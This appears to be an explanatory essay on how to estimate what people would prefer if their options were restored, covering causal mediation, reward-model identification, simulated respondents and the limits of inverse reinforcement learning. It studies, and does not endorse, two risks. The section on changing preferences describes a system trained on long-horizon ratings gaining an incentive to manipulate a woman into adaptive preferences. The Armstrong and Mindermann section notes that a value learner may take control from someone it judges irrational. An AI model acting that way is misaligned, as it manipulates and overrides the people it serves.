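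The Rajasthan survey has the same limit. Its estimates of what parents prefer when they know the future come from people who have spent their lives in a district with few opportunities for women. Only 37% of the mothers in the sample had worked for cash in the past year. Their dislike of college might weaken if graduates could easily find jobs, and no description of grooms would reveal this. To avoid embarrassing people about child marriage, the interviewers also asked what an imaginary couple would choose, so the estimates measure what respondents think parents in general prefer. They don't measure the daughters' own preferences. Of the married adolescent girls in these communities, only 12% had met and spoken to their husband alone before the wedding.

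### Direct and indirect effects

Researchers who want to divide a total effect among its causes often use causal mediation analysis. Let M = 1 if a woman knows what factory work is like and M = 0 if she doesn't. Her knowledge depends on whether there is a factory, so it has its own potential values, M(0) without one and M(1) with one. Let Y(d, m) be her preference when her access to jobs is d and her knowledge is m. The total effect then has two parts:

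E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] + E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

The term before the plus sign is the natural direct effect, the average change in preferences if jobs opened but each woman knew only what she would have known without them. The term after it is the natural indirect effect, the change that comes from the extra knowledge. The direct effect includes every influence that does not pass through M, such as higher rents or the example of neighbours, so even if the indirect effect is treated as learning, the direct effect is not simply adaptation undone.

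Both parts contain Y(1, M(0)), the preference a woman would have with jobs open and the knowledge she would have had without them. If the jobs are open, nobody can observe what she would have known if they had stayed closed. An experiment that controls both access and knowledge does not solve this problem. Suppose such an experiment finds that, with jobs open, 20% of women want paid work if they know nothing about it and 30% if they know about it. Assume knowledge puts nobody off, so 10% of women want the work only if they know about it. Suppose also that everyone learns about the work once a factory opens, and that half would have heard about it from relatives in the town even without the factory.

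If the 10% whose wishes depend on knowledge all belong to the half with informative relatives, the average of Y(1, M(0)) is 30%. If none of them do, it is 20%. Without a factory, 10% of women want paid work, so the direct effect is between 10 and 20 points of the 20-point total, and learning accounts for between none and half of the total. More data from the same experiment would not narrow this range.

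To get a single figure, researchers usually assume that what a woman would have known without a factory is unrelated to how knowledge would affect her wishes with one, at least among women of similar age, schooling and so on. This is called a cross-world assumption because it connects her life in one world to her life in another. Here it gives an average of 25%, a direct effect of 15 points and an indirect effect of 5. No experiment can test the assumption, since nobody lives in both worlds. It is also doubtful in this case, because a woman who would have asked her cousin about factory work is probably curious about it, and an accurate description may change the minds of curious women in particular.

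Wages make the problem worse. A woman who earns money may travel to the city and learn about other kinds of work, and the income may also change her preferences directly. When access to jobs changes a factor, such as income, that affects both knowledge and preferences, the usual formulas for dividing the effect no longer work, even if the researcher has recorded that factor.

### Varying options and information separately

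An alternative is to give up dividing the effect of a factory as it naturally happens, and to vary the two ingredients deliberately. This requires no cross-world assumption. Jensen's recruiters provided information together with help in getting jobs, so his trial could not separate them. A researcher could instead assign villages at random to four groups. Some would get neither a factory nor any information. Some would get only information, such as visits to a factory in another district and conversations with the women who work there. Others would get only a factory, and the rest would get both. The results might look like this:

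| | No factory | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 10% prefer paid work | 30% |
| Information | 18% | 30% |

Information alone raises the share by 8 points, from 10% to 18%, so some women who preferred home didn't need a job to change their minds. Among informed women, a factory raises it by another 12 points, to 30%. What the women had already learned on the visits can't explain those 12 points. If information alone had raised the share to 30%, there would be little reason to think that women had been suppressing a wish for jobs they couldn't have. If it had changed nothing, ignorance about factory work would be an unlikely explanation for the 20-point effect.

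The 12 points still don't measure adaptation undone, because women may learn things by doing a job that they can't learn from a visit, such as whether they mind the noise after a month. Extending the visits into several weeks of paid work would help, but it would also give these women the option for a while, so the researcher could no longer separate the effect of information from the effect of having the option. Information could also change the preferences of women who can't use it. A woman who tours a pleasant factory in another district and goes home to a village without one has a new reason to tell herself that she wouldn't have liked it. The 8 points could then underestimate what the women learned.

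The researcher could investigate new adaptation by adding a group of villages that get a factory, the information, and enough money for each household to live on one wage despite the higher rents. If fewer women wanted jobs in these villages than in the other factory villages, some women in the other factory villages had probably come to want jobs because they could no longer afford to stay at home. But a richer household may also want a second wage less for ordinary reasons, so the researcher would have to make similar payments in some of the villages without a factory.

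## How could an AI system use these methods, and what do current preference models assume?

Developers who train a reward model on pairwise comparisons already rely on causal inference, because they have labels only for the pairs that people happened to see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define the treatment as the prompt and the two answers, and set out when such data are enough for this inference.

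Let Y(x, a, b) be 1 if a person would prefer answer a to answer b as a reply to prompt x, and 0 if she would prefer b. Besides consistency and positivity, they assume unconfoundedness, which means that the prompts and answers people see are unrelated to their potential labels. Their Proposition 1 states that, under these three assumptions,

E[Y(x, a, b)] = E[Y | the person saw x, a and b]

In other words, the share who would prefer a if everyone saw this pair equals the share who prefer it among those who did see it. The labels then identify how much better one answer is than another, but not either answer's score, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt wouldn't change the predicted choices.

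Unconfoundedness often fails because chatbot users usually write the prompts whose answers they judge. Suppose women in a factory town ask how to prepare for a job interview, while women in a village without jobs ask how to make a food budget last. The labels on career advice then come almost entirely from women who want careers, and a model trained on them will probably misjudge what the village women would think of the same advice. Assigning prompts at random would solve this problem, as would recording and adjusting for whatever makes the two groups ask different questions.

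### Two experiments with reward models

No dataset could contain every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also propose a weaker form of positivity, called latent positivity. They assume that a limited number of features, such as truthfulness and tone, determine how people judge an answer. Latent positivity requires only that every combination of these features has some chance of appearing. For example, the texts might be plans for the coming year, with earning a wage and working away from home as two of the features. If every plan with a wage also involves working away from home, it is impossible to tell from the labels which of the two a woman dislikes.

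One experiment tested the effect of weak latent positivity on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each answer for truthfulness and instruction-following. The labels came from a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, so the true preferences were known. The training sets differed in how often the answer that was better on one quality was also better on the other. The table gives the percentage of new comparisons that the models predicted correctly, where guessing would get 50%.

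| Correlation between the two qualities in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons of the same kind | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| New comparisons where the two qualities conflict | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

A developer who looked only at the upper row would hardly notice the problem. It is also realistic, because the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63. More data would help here, since training includes a few comparisons where the qualities conflict.

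Their other experiment examines confounding. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some people judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the two groups saw different kinds of prompts. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for which answer would have been preferred under the other aim. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the judge's aim matched the kind of prompt, from half the time (no confounding) to always, as in the original data. They then tested the models on mismatched cases, such as a judge concerned with harmlessness seeing an ordinary request for help.

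| Aim matches prompt in training | Basic model | Separate output for each aim | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 80% | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

The adversarial model also has separate outputs, and its training discourages it from relying on features that only reveal the judge's aim. This helped when the training data included some mismatched cases. When it included none, the model was the most accurate of the three on matched cases, at 68.4%, but the least accurate on mismatched ones. The village without jobs is like the bottom row, because every label there comes from a woman without access to a job. The experiment could detect the failure only because someone had made up the missing labels, and nobody has such labels for the village.

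### The history behind the labels

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a person's potential labels as fixed by the time she sees a prompt. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict her judgements of new answers. But studying adaptation requires asking how those labels would differ if she had lived with other options. Her potential label then becomes Y(x, a, b, h), where h is her history of options. The usual data contain only one history for each person.

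Randomising prompts does not remove selection. Suppose a developer shows every woman in the region with one job town the same two plans for the coming year, one with a job and one without. The labels will correctly reproduce the earlier shares who prefer paid work, 67% in the town and 18% elsewhere. But the developer has randomised what the women read, not where they live, so the gap is still entirely due to selection. Also giving the model each woman's history would let it predict how women in the town answer, but would not show how a woman from elsewhere would answer if she had access to the town's jobs.

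They also recommend asking people to explain their choices. This could reveal that a constrained woman says no because she has nobody to look after her children. An adapted woman might sincerely reply that factories are noisy, but her circumstances could have shaped that reason as much as they shaped her preference.

### What a value learner would have to do

Suppose an assistant app serves women in several hundred villages where no employer hires women. Three years ago, a ministry started running free buses to a factory town from villages with at least 1,000 residents. To use this change, a value learner would first need an estimand, such as the effect of three years of bus service on whether women say in private that they want paid work.

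It would then need a causal graph. In an ordinary model of choice, arrows run from the available options and the person's preferences to her choice. Here the graph also needs her access to work in each earlier year, with arrows from past access to present preferences and from preferences to later access, since women who want jobs may move to find them. Schooling, family attitudes and the app's own suggestions may affect both access and preferences. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that influence doesn't exist.

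The ministry's rule allows a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold. A village with 1,010 residents is probably much like one with 990, except that it qualified for a bus. Suppose 31% of women just above the threshold want paid work, compared with 22% just below. Suppose also that the ministry did not follow its rule perfectly, so 90% of villages just above the threshold have a bus, compared with 15% just below. Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, explain that the effect in such cases is the jump in the outcome divided by the jump in treatment, as with an instrument. Here the estimated effect is 9/75, or 12 percentage points.

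Before relying on this figure, the value learner would have to check whether an unusual number of villages reported just over 1,000 residents, which would suggest that officials had inflated the count. It would also have to check whether another programme, such as one building secondary schools, used the same threshold. If the app kept conversations from before the buses started, they could show whether the women already differed.

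The result would apply only to women who use the app and live in villages of about 1,000 people where the rule decided whether a bus came. Adaptation might be stronger in hamlets of 200 people, which the result would not cover.

Outages are another possible source of natural experiments, because a technical fault can remove an option regardless of who wants it. But someone whose grocery app fails on Tuesday expects it back on Wednesday, whereas the fox is convinced that he will never get the grapes. An outage may show what people buy instead for a day, but it is unlikely to show how preferences adapt to years without an option. Studying that requires lasting changes, such as new bus routes or factory closures, which are rarer and often change other things too.

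### Can language models do the analysis?

To test language models on parts of this work, Sawarni and colleagues assembled 174 causal questions with real datasets, mostly from political science articles and textbooks. For each question, a model had to specify the full design, including the treatment, outcome and controls. The model they tested chose the right general strategy in 81% of cases but got every part of the specification right in only 38%. They count controlling for a consequence of the treatment as an error, and a researcher makes the same error by controlling for schooling when the factory came first.

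Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVerify*, checked whether the models' code produced the right estimate. Of 426 analyses that ran without an error message, 15.5% gave no usable estimate or missed the reference value by more than 50%. The best models rarely failed this check, and Anthropic's Sonnet passed it in 98% of its analyses that ran.

Models did much worse when they had to design the analysis themselves from a description of a real study. Nine models matched both the reference estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of cases. Giving them the reference design and technical conventions, such as how to calculate the standard error, raised this to 51.5%. Some of the analyses that didn't match may have been reasonable alternatives, since Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their reference analysis is the only valid one. Newer models may do better.

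Both benchmarks supply the question and the data. A value learner would have to discover the bus rule for itself and find out whether any school programme used the same threshold. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) comes closer to this task, using language-model agents to propose and criticise possible instruments for use with country-level statistics. *InterveneBench* (2026) uses 744 published policy studies to test how well models design causal research, and warns that the models may remember material from their training. Such memory wouldn't help with a natural experiment that nobody has written about.

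As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of an AI system on the full task of estimating what people would prefer if their options were restored. Past experiments could be used for such a test. For example, a researcher could give a system the interviews from the villages that Jensen's recruiters did not visit, and ask it to estimate how many children women wanted in the villages the recruiters did visit. A model might recall Jensen's results because they are public, so an unpublished trial would be a better test.

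### Options missing from the logs

A typical preference dataset contains a prompt, two answers and a label. It does not record whether the person could have acted on either answer, or which options she had before she started using the system. If a forty-year-old woman joined last year, the logs cover one year of her life. If she has given up on paid work, they may also contain no sign that she lacked that option, because she is unlikely to ask about it.

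Inferring access from behaviour can make the measure of access depend on the preference itself. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 women live near jobs, and that 40% want paid work whether or not they live near any. Only the 200 women who both want work and live near it look at job listings in the app. If the system treats looking at a listing as evidence of access, 100% of the women it counts as having access will want paid work, compared with 200 of the other 800, or 25%. It would report an effect of 75 percentage points when the true effect is zero.

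Outside records such as employers' locations, bus timetables and childcare prices are a better source, because they describe what was available whether or not anyone wanted it. They are still incomplete, since a map can show a factory two miles away but not that a woman's family forbids her to go there. Matching her to these records also requires knowing where she has lived, which raises a privacy problem that better statistics cannot solve.

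### When the system changes the preferences it measures

An assistant can also influence what options its users have and what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models a person whose reward function can change over time, including in response to the system's actions. It shows that common training objectives can reward a system for altering what people want.

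Suppose a woman in the village wants a job she cannot have. She rates each month 4 out of 10, but would rate it 8 if she stopped wanting a job. Persuading her to stop takes a month of unwelcome conversations, and she would rate that month 2. Over one month, the system gets 4 points for leaving her alone and 2 for persuading her. Over a year, it gets 12 × 4 = 48 points for leaving her alone and 2 + 11 × 8 = 90 for persuading her. A system trained to maximise her ratings over a year would therefore have an incentive to produce an adaptive preference. Training it to maximise only the current month's rating would remove this incentive, but Carroll and colleagues show that short horizons can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait.

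Another approach is to learn the woman's preferences once and judge every outcome by them. Carroll and colleagues warn that this can lead to what they call reward lock-in. If a factory opened and she became curious about working there, the system would still use her old preference for home and might steer her back to it.

Carroll and colleagues measure a system's influence against the person's "natural evolution", meaning how their reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing. This is a sensible baseline for detecting manipulation, but for the village woman it includes all the years without jobs. A system that never influenced her would leave her adaptation in place. A different baseline is the preference she would have if her options were restored, but adopting it as the goal requires a normative assumption. Carroll and colleagues also compare eight possible objectives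 for a system whose users can change. Each one either risks encouraging undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that developers should aim to govern how AI systems affect the development of people's preferences, rather than only to satisfy the preferences people have. They also review evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question, so asking is itself an intervention. If an assistant asks a woman every month whether she would like a paid job, it may give her the idea, and a later change in her answers could be due to the questions rather than the buses.

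A system can also remove the variation it needs to learn from through its choice of what to show people. Suppose it shows job listings only to women whose estimated probability of wanting them is at least 50%, and its estimate for each of 1,000 village women is 10%. None of them ever sees a listing, so positivity fails and the system gets no data that could correct its estimates. It could instead show listings to 50 of them chosen at random. Each woman's probability of seeing a listing would then be known exactly, whereas a researcher studying the job town could only estimate it. But the experiment would measure only the effect of the listings. If no bus runs to the factory, a listing doesn't give a woman back the option of working there, and it may just remind her of a job she cannot reach.

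### Simulated people with more options

A value learner cannot interview the village woman in a life where she had access to jobs, but a developer might ask a language model to imagine her in that life. Some researchers already build digital twins, which are models prompted with a real person's answers to many questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), one set of twins predicted people's survey answers 86% as consistently as the people repeated their own answers later. Another set predicted answers with about 72% accuracy but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

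Digital twins are less good at telling people apart. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares people's answers with their twins' answers on each outcome, and finds a correlation about as weak as the one between height and intelligence. These tests also only measure how well twins predict people as they are. If a woman prefers to stay at home because she has adapted to her circumstances, a perfect twin would report the same preference.

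The developer would therefore have to change the twin's circumstances, for example by adding to the prompt that a factory has hired local women for ten years. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that such a change can alter more than the researcher intends. They varied the prices of 40 grocery products in prompts to GPT-4o mini. When a price was higher, the model's answers also implied that the shopper had paid more last time and that competing products cost more. About 1,000 human respondents bought less as prices rose, but the simulated shoppers bought the most at mid-range prices.

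Other simulations have been more accurate. Gui and Toubia cite a study of 70 American experiments in which predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, although the predicted effects were too large. Their own results improved when they told the models how the experiment worked. A developer could likewise say in the prompt that a lottery decided which villages got factories, which should make the model less likely to infer that those villages differed in other ways beforehand.

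Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, explain the problem as a form of selection bias. Language models learn mostly from observational text, in which people's circumstances and characteristics go together. When a prompt changes the circumstances, the model may also change the person. If D is the condition in the prompt and X stands for the characteristics it leaves open, the average simulated answer is

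Σ E[Y | D = d, X = x] × P(X = x | D = d)

summed over the possible values of X. In a real experiment, the last term would be P(X = x), the same in both conditions. A model that imagines women near a factory as better educated could therefore reproduce the misleading 30-point gap from the earlier comparison of two villages, even though the developer meant to simulate the same woman twice.

To detect such shifts, Lin and colleagues ask simulated people about characteristics that the treatment could not have changed. If the factory opened ten years ago, for example, it cannot have affected whether a forty-year-old woman's mother went to school. They tested several models in simulated opinion surveys and conversations about books and films, and found that characteristics such as race, citizenship and political party often differed between conditions. Some of the political differences in the surveys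 might also occur in real people, because the treatment was a leading statement about politics, but that would not explain a change in race or citizenship.

Adding details to the prompts often reduced the shifts, but not in every model. General facts such as region, income and education sometimes made the shifts larger at first, while details closely related to the question helped more. In the village example, specifying the same schooling in both prompts would remove the false gap. But if the aim is to simulate access to jobs from childhood, fixing her schooling could also remove part of the real effect, just as controlling for schooling can in a regression.

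A model that kept the woman the same would still need evidence of what she would want. Texts by and about women without jobs may reflect adaptation to not having one. Texts from places where women have jobs may reflect adaptation to other constraints, such as employers who make it hard to combine work with children. Pedulla and Thébaud's respondents gave different answers when a survey described more supportive workplaces. A prompt can describe a woman with every option open to her, but the model's training data may include little writing by anyone in that position. Researchers do not seem to have measured how much this affects simulated answers.

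*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, 2026) distinguishes trying to make simulated people interchangeable with real ones from statistical calibration. Calibration uses some human answers to correct the simulated ones, and Hullman argues that it can give valid estimates under explicit assumptions, at a lower cost than using human participants alone. But for the village, calibration would need answers from comparable women who have the option. Suppose a model predicts that 12% of village women want paid work without a factory and that 45% would want it with one. Interviews in the village show that the true figure without a factory is 10%, so the developer can lower the first prediction by two points. The interviews don't show how far to correct the 45%.

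## When does an identification assumption become a claim about what people really value?

To correct the simulated 45%, the developer would have to assume something about how village women would respond to a factory. That assumption is factual, because the women's answers could prove it wrong if a factory later opened. But suppose we already knew that 10 of 100 women prefer paid work now, and that these 10 and another 20 would prefer it after ten years with a factory. We would know that the preferences of those 20 women depend on the factory, but not whether their real preference is the one they have without it or the one they would have with it. A claim about which preference is real is a normative assumption, because no observation of the women's behaviour can settle it.

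### Any values can fit any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. R represents what she values, and p turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes her skill, habits, biases and mistakes. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

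They assume that the value learner already knows π perfectly, so further observation cannot help. For the village woman, π would include what she would do if a factory opened, so a system that knew π would have no causal questions left about her behaviour.

An AI system that knew only what a woman would do in every situation would still know nothing about her values. Theorem 1 in the paper states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that ignores R and always produces π, so p(R) = π for every R. In a less artificial example, if she would turn down a factory job, she may dislike factory work and choose well, or she may long for the job and refuse it out of fear of gossip.

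More data can remove some of the other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even a researcher who knows the planner can recover the reward function only up to a term that depends on the situations a person moves between. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can remove this ambiguity, apart from a constant. But if we assume nothing about a woman's planner, we can't infer her values, however many environments we observe her in.

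Regret is the gap between how well things go by a person's values and how well they could have gone. Whatever a system does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour would give it at least half of the largest possible regret.

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this rule could pick out the right pair. They measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

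| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the woman | What a system serving that reward function would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces her behaviour whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing | Anything, since all outcomes are equally good |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, mistakes included | Keep her doing it |
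| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does | Stop her from doing it |

These pairs are simple because they need at most a few more lines of code than any compatible pair. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function gives the woman's behaviour, and the extra lines turn that behaviour into any of the three absurd pairs. If the shortest program for a compatible pair were a million bits long and the extra lines took 500 bits, no absurd pair would need more than 1,000,500 bits.

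Any pair of planner and reward function can similarly be turned into its opposite. The reward function R becomes −R, and the new planner reverses whatever reward function it receives before acting on it. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. Simplicity is therefore little help in deciding whether a woman wants paid work or wants to avoid it.

The last step of the argument is weaker, though Theorem 1 doesn't depend on it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair a sensible observer would choose is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias, and people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. But human behaviour is complicated too, and its shortest description might include a person's actual goals and biases. The sensible pair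 could then be slightly simpler than its rivals, and a rule that halves a theory's weight for each extra bit might favour it strongly. That would be lucky, since the shortest description of a brain may not divide into a planner and a reward function at all.

### Did her values change, or only how she acts on them?

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply their framework to manipulation. If someone uses propaganda or drugs to change a woman's behaviour, we can say either that she now has a different reward function and pursues it rationally, or that her reward function is the same and the manipulation has overridden her planner. Both descriptions fit everything she does.

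Adaptation can be described in the same two ways. Take one of the 20 women who prefer home now but would prefer paid work after ten years with a factory. The lack of jobs may have changed what she values, and she acts sensibly on her new values. Or she may have valued paid work all along, as Sen thought a woman without hope might, and the lack of jobs stops her from desiring or pursuing it. A value learner that adopts the first description will help her live well at home. One that adopts the second will treat a job as something she already values, and may push her towards it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system serving someone it regards as irrational can do better by its own measure if it takes control away from her.

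The same paper gives the example of Alice, a poker player who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could look up which calculation she had made, provided that the variables meant what their names suggested. If she were a person, a researcher who looked inside her head would first have to decide which brain states count as wanting something.

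### Later work on the planner

Researchers have since made progress by assuming more about the planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes one approach, which is to learn the planner from cases where the reward function is already known. This could work for a game in which an experimenter pays people for points. But to learn how adapted women act on their values, a researcher would already need to know what some of these women value, which is what is in dispute.

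Another approach is to choose a standard model of the planner and work out how ambiguous the person's rewards remain under it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for the most common models and give exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each model before the inferences about her rewards go wrong. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends such results to people who discount the future inconsistently. Their goals remain ambiguous even with infinite data, to a degree that depends on the model. A developer can use these results to see what follows from an assumption about the planner, but still has to choose the assumption.

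*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers can sometimes predict behaviour in a changed environment even when several reward functions fit the data. A system might therefore forecast how many women would take a new bus to the factory without determining what those women really value. It would need a further assumption to say whether the bus had made them better off.

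Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, finds a related problem in pairwise comparisons. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a person picks one option over another are

η + β × Δ

where Δ is how much better the option would seem on full reflection, β is how much attention she gives to the difference, and η is a pull towards one option for other reasons, such as familiarity. If 60% of village women choose a plan for staying at home over a plan with a factory job, the log-odds are about 0.4. Perhaps home is slightly better in their considered view, with Δ = 0.4, β = 1 and η = 0. Or perhaps the job is much better but hard to picture, and home is familiar, with Δ = −4, β = 0.1 and η = 0.8. Xing proves that more labels of the same kind cannot separate such cases, whatever estimator the developer uses. Response times and eye movements may contain some of the missing information.

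Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose women compare each pair among three plans 100 times. The factory job beats staying at home by 53 to 47, and beats field work by the same margin. Home beats field work by 73 to 27, because the women know both well and can easily tell them apart. When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by total wins, so it puts home first with 120 wins and the job second with 106, even though the job beat both alternatives. The model is likely to rank an option too low in this way when nobody in the village has lived with it.

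### Good predictions from the wrong values

Armstrong and Mindermann's value learner had complete information about what the woman would do. A real system has only a limited record of behavior and evaluates its model by how well it predicts that record. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans explain how this can lead the system to infer the wrong values. If the model wrongly includes an action that a person could not take, the system may infer that she greatly values avoiding it. For example, if the model included a nearby factory but not a family's ban on working there, the system would treat each day at home as a choice against paid work.

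The error may barely reduce the model's predictive accuracy. In one of their examples, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes her real goal could do better, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99%, and a developer comparing the two on accuracy would choose the wrong model.

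They also simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A standard model, built on the assumption that she plans perfectly apart from random errors, assigned a high probability after six days to her not caring about the task. When she finished it, the model attributed the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate of how much she cared ended up only slightly higher than before the first day. A model that allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

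Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* points out that calling a hidden variable "the utility function" does not make it one. He suggests judging a model by its predictions in many counterfactual situations as well as in the one that produced the data, but admits that it is unclear how to train a system this way when nobody observes the counterfactuals. This test would help in the village, because the fixed-taste and adaptation models predict different outcomes when a factory opens. It could not show whether the adapted woman's values changed or only how she acts on them, because both descriptions predict the same behavior in every situation.

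### Choices that depend on the default

Economists have a method for inferring preferences when choices depend on something that should not matter, such as which option is the default. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, call this a frame. Suppose 40% of employees join a pension plan when they have to opt in, and 90% join when they have to opt out. If nobody does the opposite of what the default encourages, there are three kinds of employee.

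| | Must opt in | Must opt out | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enrol | Enrol | Enrol | 40% |
| Follow the default | Stay out | Enrol | 50% |
| Never enrol | Stay out | Stay out | 10% |

Half of the employees choose consistently, meaning that they would make the same choice under either default. (This is unrelated to the consistency assumption of causal inference.) Goldin and Reck assume that consistent choosers prefer what they choose, so 0.4/0.5, or 80%, of them prefer to enrol. The calculation needs only one observation of each employee, as long as the default an employee faces is unrelated to how she would choose and does not change what anyone wants.

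They applied the method to a large American company that switched its retirement plan from opt-in to opt-out in April 1998. Enrolment among new employees was 49.1% under the old policy and 85.9% under the new one. By the same arithmetic, 63.2% chose consistently, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol.

The method doesn't show what the employees who follow the default prefer. The share of all employees who prefer enrolment could be anywhere from 49.1%, if none of them prefer it, to 85.9%, if all of them do. To get a single figure, Goldin and Reck have to assume something about these people. If their preferences match those of consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race, the share for the whole company is 75.0%. If they follow the default because they have too little at stake to make switching worth the effort, one version of a model based on that assumption gives 69.2%.

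### When the frame is a lack of jobs

A researcher could try to apply this method to adaptation by treating the presence of a factory as the frame. Of 100 women in the village, 10 would prefer paid work whether or not there is a factory, 70 would prefer to stay at home either way, and the other 20 have preferences that depend on whether there is one. The researcher would conclude that 80 women have consistent preferences and that 70 of those 80, or 87.5%, really prefer to stay at home.

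But the earlier invented figures included a third condition, in which jobs were open from childhood and 60 of the 100 women would want paid work. Unless growing up beside a factory put some women off, those 60 include 30 of the 70 whose preference for home was supposedly real. These 30 women adapted so thoroughly that ten years of access would not change their answer, much as a job offer made no difference to the never-takers in the job lottery. The researcher would take their unchanged answer as proof that they really preferred home.

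Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their assumption fails when people make the same mistake under every observed frame. Their example is an employee who cares too much about the present and therefore refuses a good savings plan whatever the default is. Adding frames would help only if one of them changed the choice. Comparing childhoods would reclassify the 30 women, but others might want paid work only if their mothers had worked too.

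It is also doubtful that a factory is a frame. Goldin and Reck point out that someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer has made no mistake, because the season changes what she wants. For a pension default, it is reasonable to assume that preferences stay the same, since few people's wish to save depends on which box an employer has ticked. Ten years beside a factory could change a woman's friends, skills and idea of a normal life. If we call the factory a frame, we assume that she has one real preference, which the lack of jobs only obscured, whereas if we compare it to a season, we assume that her preference changed. Choice data like those from pension enrolment are the same under both assumptions.

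### Value judgements inside causal assumptions

Analysts have to make several choices before they can estimate a counterfactual preference, and each choice can involve a judgement about what people really value. Most analysts would not say that they are making such judgements.

| What the analyst has to choose | Example | Value judgement it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Which options count as restored | A job with free childcare | Women are owed childcare as well as the chance to work |
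| Which population is the standard | Women born in a town with jobs | The town's women want what people want when nothing has distorted their preferences |
| Which channels count as distortion | Keep the effect of information, remove the effect of low confidence | A preference is a woman's own if she learned her way to it, but not if she lost heart |
| Which measure counts as preference | Stated ideals | What a woman aspires to matters more than whether she is content |

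An analyst can make any of these choices without making the accompanying judgement. For instance, an analyst might use data from the town's women only to forecast what village women would say if they had grown up with jobs. If a factory opened in the village, researchers could eventually check that forecast, but they could not check in the same way whether the town's preferences are the undistorted ones.

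Running the comparison backwards can reveal the hidden judgement. A researcher could also use the data and assumptions of the German comparison to ask how much more West Germans would have wanted from the state under eastern institutions. If switching systems changed preferences by the same amount in either direction, the two effects would differ only in sign. The analyst decides which condition to label "restored" in the formula for τ.

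The wording of a result can also hide a claim about what people really value. "After ten years with a factory, 20 more women would prefer paid work" is a forecast. An analyst who writes instead that 20 women have a suppressed wish for paid work has added, without any new data, a claim about which preference is really theirs.

The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* treat every technical choice in preference learning as a value choice. This seems too broad, since some choices affect only how precisely a system estimates a quantity everyone has agreed on. But the slides give a good example of a value choice that looks technical. An assistant that helps academics review papers might learn mostly from people who write long reviews, on the assumption that they are the most thorough. Those people may simply be professors with time to spare, and the assistant would learn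 little from a postdoc who writes reviews after a 60-hour week.

### Is there a real preference to recover?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that many behavioural economists treat a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The shell produces errors, so to find the person's real preferences, the economist tries to work out what the agent inside would have chosen. They object that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. If a cafeteria's display makes a customer want cake rather than fruit, he need not have made any error of reasoning, and better reasoning and more information might not give him a preference that is independent of the display.

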